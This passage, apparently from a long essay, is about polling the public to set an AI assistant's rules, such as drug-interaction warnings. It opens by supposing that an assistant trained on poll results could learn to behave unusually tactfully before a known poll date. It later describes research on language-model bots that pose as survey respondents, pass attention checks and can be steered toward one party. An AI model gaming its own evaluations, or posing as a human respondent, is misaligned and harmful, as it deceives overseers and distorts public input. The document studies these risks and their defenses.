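Publishing the questions early gives critics time to object and stops anyone from rewording a question after a disappointing trial run. But it also lets the system prepare people for those questions. If the assistant's training rewards a good result on a question about intrusive warnings, and everyone knows the poll is on March 1, the assistant could learn to be unusually tactful in February. The developer could publish the questions but let the independent body pick the date at random. Fixed questions also conflict with AI interviewing, because an interviewer that can't choose its follow-ups only does what a questionnaire does, more slowly. The poll could ask the fixed question first, count only that answer, and use the conversation to understand it.

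Having an independent body run the poll does the most to limit steering, because it takes several decisions away from the system. But the body may be less independent than it appears. If the developer supplies the list of users, the developer can still influence who is on it, so the body needs its own way to reach the public, such as postal addresses. If the developer pays, the body may worry about its next contract. And if the body uses the developer's model to draft questions, conduct interviews or sort the answers, it brings the system back into the polling process.

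Split wordings are cheap but need large samples. With 1,000 respondents divided into two halves, the margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.062

or about 6 points. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the 21 points between "forbid" and "not allow", but not a slant of 4 points, which could still decide a close poll. Cutting the margin to 3 points takes about 4,300 people. Split wordings also reveal nothing if both versions lean the same way, as they might if the system wrote them both. It would be better to have someone who wants the warnings write one version and someone who dislikes them write the other. If the rule wins under both, the developer can be fairly confident that the wording didn't decide it.

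None of the three deals well with what people experience before the poll. To address that, the developer needs to find a control group while it still can, and repeat the poll after some months.

All of these measures limit how a system can influence a poll but don't remove its incentive to do so. To remove that incentive, the developer has to keep the poll's outcome from affecting the score of the model that asks the questions. It could use a separate model as the interviewer and never train that model on how the results turned out for the product. It could also avoid comparing scores across rules, so that an easy rule gives the assistant no advantage. The company's staff would still know which answers are cheap to build, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company ask the questions even when no AI system is involved.

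## False and strategic answers

Respondents can distort a poll even when an outside body runs it. Suppose the poll asks how strict the marmalade assistant should be about drug interactions. A company that sells herbal supplements, some of which react badly with common medicines, would prefer that the assistant give no warnings. It could open a few hundred fake accounts and have a program answer "no warnings" from each one. Or it could urge its real customers to give that answer, even though most of them would happily accept a brief warning.

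These tactics need different remedies. Identity checks can remove the invented accounts, but they don't stop real customers from overstating their views. A counting rule that makes exaggeration pointless would address that, but it would still count the invented accounts as people.

### Programs that pass for people

A fake respondent is a program that answers a survey while passing for a person, unlike the simulated respondents that researchers use openly. Older programs gave random or garbled answers, which pollsters could usually spot. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a language model would be harder to detect. He built a program that answered questionnaires as an invented person with a given age, education, income, home state and party. Most of the tests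 used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

The answers were mostly consistent across 43,800 evaluations. Invented people with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sporting events. The program also faced 20 attention checks, questions that survey companies plant to catch careless people and crude programs. It failed 10 of 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. News reports on the study often lead with that figure, which covers only the attention checks. The program was less convincing on other questions. It named about 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

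He then added an instruction to favor one party. Support for the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97% when the instruction favored the Republicans and fell to 1% when it favored the Democrats. The program kept reporting its invented person's own party, so a pollster who weighted the sample by party would not have noticed the manipulation.

### How few answers it takes

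A poll of 1,500 people that splits 51 to 49 has 765 people on one side and 735 on the other. If 31 fake respondents join the smaller side, that side leads 766 to 765. Westwood did similar arithmetic for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate led.

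Reversing a two-point lead in a poll of this size means little, because each side's share has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A second sample with no fake respondents could easily have reversed the order too. Westwood's other estimate is more worrying. With 55 to 97 fake respondents, roughly 3 to 6% of the average sample, the new leader would have been ahead by more than the margin of error.

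Chance errors also tend to cancel out across several polls, whereas fake respondents with the same instructions push every poll in the same direction. Westwood simulated a series of ten polls and added fewer than 30 fake answers to each of five, which reduced a narrow lead in the average to an apparent tie.

A two-thirds requirement would not protect an AI developer from this. If 650 of 1,000 people want warnings, 50 added yes answers bring the result to exactly two-thirds. Blocking a rule takes fewer added answers, because each no offsets two yeses. If 680 of 1,000 want warnings, 21 added no answers bring the result below two-thirds.

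### The dispute over Westwood's study

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the paper overstates the danger by running together three different things:

- a person who gets help from a chatbot with some answers
- a program that completes a survey after a human gives it the link
- a program that keeps an account on a survey panel and completes surveys there with no human involved

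Critics say Westwood showed that a program can get through one questionnaire, but that his warning of an "existential threat" depends on such programs also going undetected on survey platforms. Companies such as Prolific follow each account over time, check the devices people use and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A program would have to build up a believable history without being flagged by these checks.

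The critics are right about the limits of what the experiment tested. To save time, Westwood mostly generated the answers directly instead of entering them into a survey website, and he did not try to get his program onto a real panel. He acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to select them. The complaint that he withheld his code is weaker. According to the October 2025 draft of his paper, he published the code that generates and analyzes the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

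The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Westwood's paper in November 2025. It rejected the reply on May 22, 2026, and Rothschild and colleagues then posted it themselves. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, according to the letter. Four of the five also helped write *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), a report for the main American pollsters' association, so they know the field well. But Prolific sells access to online respondents and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Westwood's paper won a PNAS prize (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). Neither the prize nor the rejection is evidence of how many fake respondents real panels contain.

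### Counting fake respondents in real panels

Westwood and Samuel Frederick tried to measure AI use on one platform in a 2026 letter, treating typing speed and pasting as signs of it. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter left out the questionnaire and the sampling method, and that its rate is probably too high because the audit took none of the usual steps to discourage people from using chatbots. Such signs can mislead. Another research group thought odd response times pointed to bots in its Prolific data, but conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that the response times did not establish this.

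A better audit must also measure how often real people fail the same tests. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and hardly any humans. Only 2.4% of the people failed one or more of these five. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

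| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not statistically different from the rate among people surveyed in person. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes "significant penetration" of every major platform, which is more than the Prolific figure supports. The samples are also small. Cint Theorem's 11.8% is nine people, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A failed test also doesn't prove that a program was answering, because people at home can look things up or paste in text, which nobody did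 in front of a research assistant.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found AI agents at rates of 11 to 16% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and that the participants all had high approval ratings from earlier surveys. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and says nobody can verify the claims because outside researchers have no access to the tool.

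In a trial, the tool detected all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and misclassified none of 124 humans as AI. But a tool that misses 2.4% of such surveys would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 125. The trial also included only five kinds of agent, one of which Prolific had made.

CloudResearch's own estimate is lower still. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* puts fully autonomous agents at less than 0.1% of the company's traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues flagged 10.8% of respondents on its Connect panel. The company counted only cases it was confident about, while the researchers counted everyone who failed any test, so the true rate probably lies between the two. All these sources report fake respondents, and both comparisons of platforms found far more of them on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, so an AI developer's choice of panel matters a great deal.

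Polls about AI may be especially vulnerable to false answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the people who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer statistically different from the in-person result. A developer that kept those answers would overestimate how relaxed the public is about AI, whether the answers came from programs or from people who had a chatbot's help.

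Human respondents also cause much of the trouble. The preprint found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than AI agents did. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people abroad, some with little English, who buy and sell Mechanical Turk account numbers to get access to paid surveys. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them were using a chatbot, but participants can easily give one an open-ended question about what an AI should be like, such as PRISM's, and the developer would then be collecting a model's answers about how models should behave.

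A survey that anyone with the link can take is at greater risk than any panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey that was expected to draw about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

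In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission was flooded with public comments, which did not require a language model to produce. The commission had invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. In *Fake Comments* (2021), the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

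Both sides benefited from fake comments. A campaign funded by large broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. It hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms instead attached real people's names and addresses to comments those people had never seen. The attorney general's office did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though it said the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old college student used software and made-up names to submit more than 7.7 million comments for keeping the rule.

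In a comment period, unlike a poll, regulators are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count responses. But the campaign's organizers wanted the appearance of broad public support, which a large number of comments provides. An AI developer that invites everyone to comment on its written rules will get useful arguments, but it should not report how many people were on each side.

### Real people with a reason to mislead

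Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment knew that their votes would produce rules for a chatbot. Telling people this gives them a reason to think carefully, but it can also give them a reason to misreport their views.

Suppose 100 users choose among three policies on warnings, and the one with the most votes wins. Forty-five want no warnings, 35 want brief warnings, and 20 want every known interaction listed. Those 20 like brief warnings second best. If everyone votes honestly, "no warnings" wins with 45 votes. If the 20 vote for brief warnings instead, brief warnings win by 55 to 45, and the 20 avoid the result they like least. The false answers arguably improved the outcome, since a majority prefers brief warnings to none, but they also left the developer with data in which nobody wants the full list.

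A different counting rule would not fix this in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this, in 1973 and 1975, for rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and always pick exactly one winner without using chance. Suppose voters may have any ranking and at least three options can win. Then either a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking, or the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favorite among the options that can win.

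Asking for ratings, as the CoVal project did, does not prevent strategic answers, because Gibbard proved a broader result that also covers ratings. Someone who mildly likes a criterion can give it the top rating, which helps it more than an honest rating would.

The theorem still allows honest polling in some cases. With only two options, a voter under majority rule has nothing to gain by choosing the one she likes less. A rule that draws one respondent at random and adopts her favorite also gives everyone a reason to be honest, but few people would want a lottery to set a drug-safety policy. The theorem doesn't apply to individual settings, because there is no single winner. A user who cares only about her own assistant would gain nothing by misreporting how strict she wants it to be.

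The theorem proves only that someone could gain by lying in some situation, not how often this happens. The 20 users had to know roughly how the other 80 would vote. In a one-time survey of strangers, hardly anyone knows that, and one answer in a thousand rarely changes the result. Repeated polls with published results make other people's votes easier to guess, and an organized group can tell its members what to answer. Rules that give small groups extra weight, such as the Polis measure, also increase the effect of coordinated false answers within one of those groups.

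### The mean and the median

If the options lie along a line, a developer can avoid most of the problem of strategic answers by using the median, or middle answer, instead of the mean. Suppose five people want strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean and median are both 4. If the person who wants 6 reports 10, the mean rises to (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 10)/5 = 4.8, closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 4.

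She can't move the median in her favor. Any answer above 4 leaves the same person in the middle, and an answer below 4 pulls the median down, further from 6. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so each of them does best by telling the truth.

If the developer takes the mean, the others also have reason to exaggerate. If all five keep adjusting their answers until none can do better, they end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is again 4, by coincidence, but the developer sees a public split between two extremes that nobody wants.

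The median's protection depends on each person having one ideal level and liking other levels less the further they are from it. Some people may not think this way about warnings. A user might want every interaction mentioned or none, because a few warnings would make her assume that everything else was safe. If the median is 4, she may report 0 to bring it down even though 10 is her ideal. If a poll covers wording, timing and which drugs to include as well as strictness, there may also be no single scale on which to find a median.

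The median also ignores how far people's answers are from it. If the five honestly wanted 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10, the median would still be 4, and the two who take dangerous combinations of medicines would have no more influence than if they had wanted 5. An exaggerated answer looks the same as a sincere extreme one, so a rule that can't reward exaggeration can't respond to real intensity either.

### Learning from people who may mislead

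In an assistance game with one human, that person has no reason to lie, but with several, each may want the robot to favor her over the others. Fickinger and colleagues found that honesty can still be in a person's interest if she has to give something up to mislead the robot. In their model, people first do some work for themselves, the robot infers from it what they want, and the robot then acts to maximize their total benefit. To mislead it, a person has to spend her own time on work she values less.

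If people's own work supplies a large enough share of the total benefit, each of them does best to work honestly whatever the others do. This result doesn't require a dictator or a limit of two outcomes. But the robot must leave much of the benefit for people to produce themselves, so the guarantee weakens as the robot becomes more useful. The result doesn't carry over directly to polls, because ticking a box takes no work. A developer could get somewhat closer to the guarantee by asking people to live with the setting they recommend for a month before counting their answer.

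Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods of training models on people's choices between replies, including some designed for people with differing views, give raters an incentive to misreport. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. But with k raters, any method that fully removes this incentive can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible result, so with ten raters it could deliver only a tenth of the benefit.

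Their compromise fits a separate reward model to each rater's choices, takes the median of those models, and scores replies cautiously where data are scarce. A rater can gain only a little by lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and choices grow, provided that the data cover the relevant kinds of reply. The method needs many choices from each person. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise gave about 18 evaluations each, which is very little data for estimating what one person wants across everything an assistant does.

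### What the defenses cost

Mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses is the strongest defense against fake respondents. The pollster picks the households, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing accounts. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune, but they are slower and more expensive than an online panel. Suppose each mail answer costs ten times as much, so a budget for 3,000 online answers buys only 300 by mail. The margin of error rises from 1.8 points to 5.7. If opinion is evenly divided and 5% of the online answers are fakes that all say yes, the online result is off by 2.5 points. Including chance error, the typical error is about 2.7 points online and 2.9 by mail. With a somewhat higher share of fakes, the mailed survey is more accurate, ignoring each method's other errors.

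Identity checks let pollsters keep using online panels but reduce respondents' privacy. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show a government ID and take a matching selfie. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes phone verification, location checks and matching against voter records. Westwood points out that a check at the start doesn't guarantee that the same person completes the survey. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect that biometric checks are most likely to be refused by undocumented workers, political minorities and others with a reason to avoid official lists.

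Refusals to verify identity can bias a poll more than the fake answers that verification removes. In a hypothetical poll, 1,500 real people are evenly split on drug warnings, and supporters are more likely to take medicines they would rather not have linked to their passports. If 10% of supporters and 4% of opponents refuse the check, 675 supporters and 720 opponents remain, a gap of 3.2 points. Thirty fake answers that all favored one side would have produced a gap of only 2 points. An independent body could reduce refusals by verifying people and then deleting the link between their names and their answers, but respondents would have to trust it to do so.

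Detection tests are less of a burden on honest respondents, but they work only while attackers don't know them. Zhang and colleagues had independent experts build agents to get past their survey. The tests always caught the six agents whose builders hadn't seen them, but never caught the one whose builder knew them in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, compared with the $1 that participants earned, so the researchers consider it useless for making money. Gordon's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* also lists poor economics among the reasons not to panic. But poor economics protects a poll much better from petty fraud than from someone who cares about the result, such as the supplement company. At $6.23 each, the 31 answers that reverse a 51–49 poll would cost the company $193, plus whatever it took to get 31 accounts onto the panel.

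A robust counting rule, such as taking the median, limits the damage from fake answers that go undetected. If 5% of 1,000 answers are fake 10s and the honest answers average 4, the fakes raise the mean by 0.3. The median moves only to about the 53rd percentile of the honest answers, which is often the same whole number as before. The median doesn't offer this protection on a yes-or-no question, where it is the majority's answer.

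The developer can also limit how far any one poll moves the objective. If strictness can change by at most half a level per quarterly poll, someone who wants to push it from 4 to 7 has to corrupt six polls in a row and risks getting caught each time. The limit also makes honest users wait 18 months for the same change, even if they all want it. That may be acceptable for a matter of taste, but not if doctors have just discovered that a common drug is dangerous with grapefruit. An exception for emergencies would help, as long as the evidence comes from pharmacologists and not from another poll.

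## What authority a poll result has

Suppose the developer polled a random sample that included people without accounts, an outside body asked the questions, hardly any answers were fake, and respondents confirmed that the new rule matches what they meant. Sixty-two percent wanted the assistant to mention dangerous drug interactions once per conversation, so it now does. One user, who was not polled and would have said no, finds the warnings tiresome. The developer can show that most people disagree with her, but she may still ask why their opinion should decide how her own assistant behaves.

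A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The developer could offer someone who disagrees at least five kinds of reason.

| Source of legitimacy | The developer's answer to her | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 62% of people really do want the warnings | A bad sample, a slanted question or fake answers |
| Consent | She agreed to let the developer settle such matters | She had no real alternative, or can't withdraw |
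| Fair procedure | Her opinion had the same chance of counting as anyone else's | The developer picked the question or the counting rule to suit itself |
| Good outcomes | The warnings prevent more harm than they cause | Evidence that the harm is very rare |
| Accountability | Someone has to justify the rule to her and can be made to change it | Nobody outside the company can overrule it |

A poll's accuracy alone gives a person very little reason to defer to its result. An accurate poll of her neighbors about the color of her front door would not entitle them to repaint it. Random selection treats her fairly, but if an AI developer polls 1,000 of 260 million adults, her chance of taking part is 1 in 260,000. Courts also choose jurors by lot, and people accept jury verdicts partly because a law gave juries that power in advance and a higher court can review the case.

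Consent also gives a developer less authority than it seems to. A user who accepts the terms of service can't agree on anyone else's behalf, and her agreement doesn't last forever. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a government's legitimacy as depending on citizens being able to object to its current actions and revoke their consent, as well as on their having shaped its plans beforehand. By that standard, a developer can't treat a poll in March as permission to ignore complaints in June.

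The more harm a system can do and the harder it is to avoid, the more legitimacy it needs. Software that screens job applicants needs much more than a drug warning that users can switch off. Some decisions, such as how a newspaper redesigns its recipe column, need no public mandate. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases its case for public involvement on systems that influence who gets a loan, who gets into university and what political content people see.

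### Asimov's "Franchise"

Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955) is set in a United States where measurement has replaced voting. A computer called Multivac already holds vast data about the country and needs only one citizen's reactions to complete its calculation. It picks Norman Muller, a store clerk in Indiana. Instruments record his bodily responses while he answers questions such as what he thinks of the price of eggs, but nobody asks him whom he wants as president. Multivac then works out who has won, and Muller goes home proud of having voted. According to Revel and Pénigaud, Asimov drew on Gallup's prediction of Roosevelt's victory in 1936 and the forecast of Eisenhower's 1952 landslide by an early computer, UNIVAC I.

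If Multivac always named the candidate who would have won a full election, it would be more accurate than a real election, in which some ballots are lost and some people can't vote because they can't wait in line. It would also do as well as voting at producing good outcomes, if a good outcome means getting the candidate the voters would have chosen.

Revel and Pénigaud still think people would have less reason to accept the result. People can't give informed consent to a transfer of power unless they understand its rules and know that everyone else does. Counting ballots is crude, but anybody can follow it and see that each person counts once. Citizens also need to share control equally and be able to contest a decision, but a language model can't be held accountable for its choices as an official can. It can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, but it isn't liable if the reason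 is false. And if everyone believed the model's judgment was better than theirs, nobody would feel qualified to contradict it.

A defender of Multivac could answer some of these objections by proposing to publish its code and let a court overrule it. But Multivac would still be predicting how people would vote if there were an election, and people form many of their political opinions because an election is coming. They hear the candidates, argue with their relatives and eventually have to choose. After fifty years without elections, they would have little reason to do any of this, so Multivac would be predicting the result of a campaign that never took place.

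The other problem is that even perfect knowledge of everyone's opinions doesn't determine a single result. Three reasonable counting rules produced three different policies from the votes of the 120 users on drug warnings. Someone would have had to choose Multivac's rule, and could not have settled that choice by measuring anything. Revel and Pénigaud therefore describe polls and elections as "reasonable representations" of a collective will that has no definite form.

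The same reasoning applies to simulated respondents. Even a perfect simulation could match a poll only in accuracy, because the people it imitates have not agreed to anything or even learned that there was a question. Their lack of consent matters a great deal for a rule that nobody can switch off, but hardly at all for a default that each user can change.

### A majority that is not at risk

Polling users doesn't guarantee that acting on the result is legitimate, because the decision may also affect people who weren't polled. Suppose an AI assistant ends every grapefruit recipe with a line advising the cook to check whether anyone eating it takes a cholesterol drug. In an accurate poll of 1,000 users, 70% want the line removed. But the line protects the people those users cook for, and the developer didn't poll any of them.

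Including these people might reverse the result. If each user cooks for two others, and all of those others want to keep the line, 2,300 of the 3,000 people affected want to keep it, or 77%. But if there is only one such person for every five users, 500 of 1,200 want to keep it, or 42%, and the majority still wants it gone.

The husband's objection is about as strong in either case. Removing the line would save the users a moment's irritation but could leave him seriously ill, and they can't accept that risk for him as they could for themselves. The poll is good evidence that the line annoys people, which gives the developer a good reason to shorten it but not the authority to remove it.

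If taken too far, this argument could be used to justify almost any warning, since almost any product could hurt somebody. The developer therefore needs to ask pharmacologists how often the line prevents harm. If it would prevent one mild stomachache in ten million recipes, the developer should probably do what the 70% prefer.

### Gallup, Blumer and Verba

Political pollsters have had to defend the authority of their results since the 1930s. George Gallup made his case in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), written with Saul Rae. Elections are infrequent, and a vote for a candidate reveals little about what the voter thinks of any one law. Between elections, legislators hear mainly from organized interests. Gallup thought legislators could learn from regular polls what everyone else wanted on each issue, and would still make the decisions themselves. Revel and Pénigaud quote the political theorist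 Bernard Manin, who observed that the growth of polling also revived the ideal of direct democracy, because polls seemed to reveal what people wanted without anyone in between.

The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in a 1948 article, *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, that pollsters treat society as a collection of separate individuals who all count the same. In practice, he said, opinion affects decisions through groups such as unions, businesses and farm organizations, which differ in power and determination, and officials have to judge which of them to take seriously. An official who reads that 62% of people favor a bill learns nothing about whether any of them will act on it. Blumer accepted that polls could predict elections, because ballots do count equally. Bourdieu later made much the same objection. Both objections are stronger as descriptions of how officials behave than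 as arguments about how they should.

The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) that surveys come closer than other kinds of participation to the democratic ideal of an equal voice. Writing to officials, giving money and organizing campaigns all take resources that some people have and others don't, so politicians hear an unrepresentative set of views. A random survey gives every citizen the same chance of being heard, and the interviewer makes contact with them.

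Verba's argument depends on people answering. Even if everyone on the list has the same chance of selection, they don't all have the same chance of being heard when only a few percent of those invited respond. Respondents also have an equal voice only on questions that someone else has chosen. Despite these limits, Verba's argument is the best reason for an AI developer to run a poll. Blumer explains that the developer may find the result easy to ignore because the users in a random sample have never met and have no organization that could object.

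### Delegates and trustees

A politician who has heard everyone equally still has to decide how far to obey them. A delegate does what constituents want, while a trustee does what he or she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defense of the trustee in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. The voters could still vote him out, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest in Bristol because he could see that he would lose.

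An assistant acting as a delegate would drop the line about cholesterol drugs because 70% of users want it gone. It would reproduce every flaw in the poll, including the omission of the husband. An assistant acting as a trustee would keep the line if it judged that guests needed it. But Burke's constituents could question him and remove him. Users can put some pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor, but the husband can't because he isn't a user. Unless the people affected can remove or overrule it, an AI system has a weaker claim to be a trustee than Burke had.

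One solution is to divide decisions between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that residents should have power over a system's objectives, its constraints and the risks they find acceptable, and that experts should work within those limits. For drug warnings, the public would decide how much danger justifies an interruption, and pharmacologists would decide which combinations are that dangerous. This works only if the people who bear the risks help decide which ones are acceptable.

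In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin suggested that a representative may go against people's wishes, but should not do so often, and needs a good explanation in terms of their interests. An AI developer could likewise follow the majority on defaults that affect only the user, and depart from it to protect other people as long as a named person explains why. The assistant should then act more like a civil servant than a delegate or a trustee. It would apply the published rule, report cases where the rule works badly, and leave any changes to people who can lose their jobs over them.

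### Polls that change the words

Politicians who know what the public wants don't always do it. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro examined the fight over President Clinton's health care reform in 1993 and 1994. They found that politicians on both sides chose their policies largely for reasons other than public opinion, then used polls to find the language most likely to win support. Jacobs and Shapiro called this "crafted talk". An AI developer could do the same by testing which wording of a refusal annoys people least, without asking whether the assistant should refuse.

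Other research suggests that opinion does affect policy. Shapiro himself, with Benjamin Page, studied changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and reported in 1983 that when policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson found that policy tended to follow shifts in how much government the public wanted. Neither result proves that politicians obeyed the polls, since leaders may have persuaded the public first, or events may have changed both opinion and policy. The findings are also compatible, since politicians may follow the public's general direction over several years while using polls to sell a particular bill.

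AI companies' records are too short for a similar study. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI sorted the proposed amendments into clarifications and changes of principle, and on political content it adopted only a clarification. That is only one exercise, but after more polls, outsiders could count how often the public got a company to do something it hadn't already intended to do.

### Facebook's three votes

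Facebook promised to treat some user votes as binding, not just advisory. In February 2009 it had changed its terms of service, and a consumer blog claimed that the new terms gave the company complete control over users' data, even after they deleted it. Facebook restored the old terms after protests and the threat of a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On February 26, Facebook (2009) announced that users would be able to comment and vote on its governing documents. The result would be binding if more than 30% of all active registered users voted. Product decisions would not be put to a vote.

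The company held three votes under this rule:

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Users | About 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Turnout needed for a binding result | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Result | 74% for the new documents | 87% for keeping the old ones | 88% for keeping the old ones |
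| Outcome | Facebook adopted the new documents | Facebook adopted the new documents | Facebook adopted the new documents and ended the votes |

The figures for the first vote come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), and those for the second from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, which reproduces Facebook's statement. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, reported the third vote's figures in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) and stressed that the company had tried to encourage voting through emails and news feeds.

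Facebook adopted its proposed documents all three times. It waived the threshold in 2009 and relied on it in 2012. The waiver did not harm the majority of voters, who wanted the new documents, but because of it the rule never worked against the company.

The threshold was also nearly impossible to reach. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) pointed out that the old and new documents were so similar that working out the differences took an hour. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that both the 30% requirement and the one-week voting period were hard to meet. In 2009 Facebook had said it would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% in 2012.

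A turnout requirement can also reward people for not voting. Suppose 28 out of 100 users want to reject a change and 4 support it. If they all vote, turnout is 32% and the rejection is binding. If the 4 supporters don't vote, turnout is 28% and the company can make the change anyway.

This doesn't mean that Facebook should have obeyed the 88%. The voters were volunteers, and people who are angry about a change are more likely to vote on it. If a billion users had been evenly divided, the December result would have required only about 12 in every 10,000 opponents to vote, compared with 1.6 in every 10,000 supporters. In Meng's equation, this is a correlation of only 0.02 between voting and opinion. A random sample of 1,000 users would have been much better evidence of what users wanted. But Facebook had promised users a vote, and it never ran such a poll to check whether the 88% were typical.

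The company gave two main reasons for ending the votes. The first was the rule that triggered them. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) explains that a proposal went to a vote if it received more than 7,000 substantive comments. According to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012), Facebook complained that this encouraged users to write more comments instead of better ones. The second reason was that the company now had other oversight. Schrage, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, cited regular privacy audits under a settlement with the FTC, an audit by the Irish data protection authority, and supervision by the US financial regulator. Regulators can impose penalties, which users could not, so this oversight did make the company more accountable. But the company now answered to officials and no longer, even in principle, to its users.

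Schrage reported that user comments and discussions with regulators led to clarifications in December 2012, including new language about sharing information with affiliated companies. The public thus influenced some of the wording, as in Jacobs and Shapiro's account of health care.

ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who had dismissed the first vote as "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism. Whatever Facebook intended, its promise would have been more credible if it had covered more decisions, set a threshold that users could reach, and had an outside body to enforce it. Because an AI assistant's behavior is the product, a developer that copied Facebook's exclusion of product decisions would leave users almost nothing to vote on.

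### Advice that a company can ignore

Revel and Pénigaud think AI-assisted polls should guide people and not bind them, so they would not want a better version of Facebook's promise. They compare the results to a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route. They judge such tools by whether people can recognize themselves in the result (the mirror criterion) and whether people have considered their own wishes alongside other people's conflicting ones (the reflective criterion). The user poll about the recipe line fails both, since the husband doesn't appear in it and the users never heard from anyone like him.

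Even a result that met both criteria would remain advice. Revel and Pénigaud borrow a model from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in which public debate raises problems and arguments, while parliaments, courts and governments make binding decisions, explain them and correct them later. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) endorses a similar division, proposed by Lazar and Manuali, in which language models support informal public debate but are kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions.

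This advice is sensible for a state, where citizens can vote out officials who ignore them, but less convincing for a company. The managers who receive an AI developer's poll results do not face an election, so they can adopt the findings that suit them and call the rest advisory.

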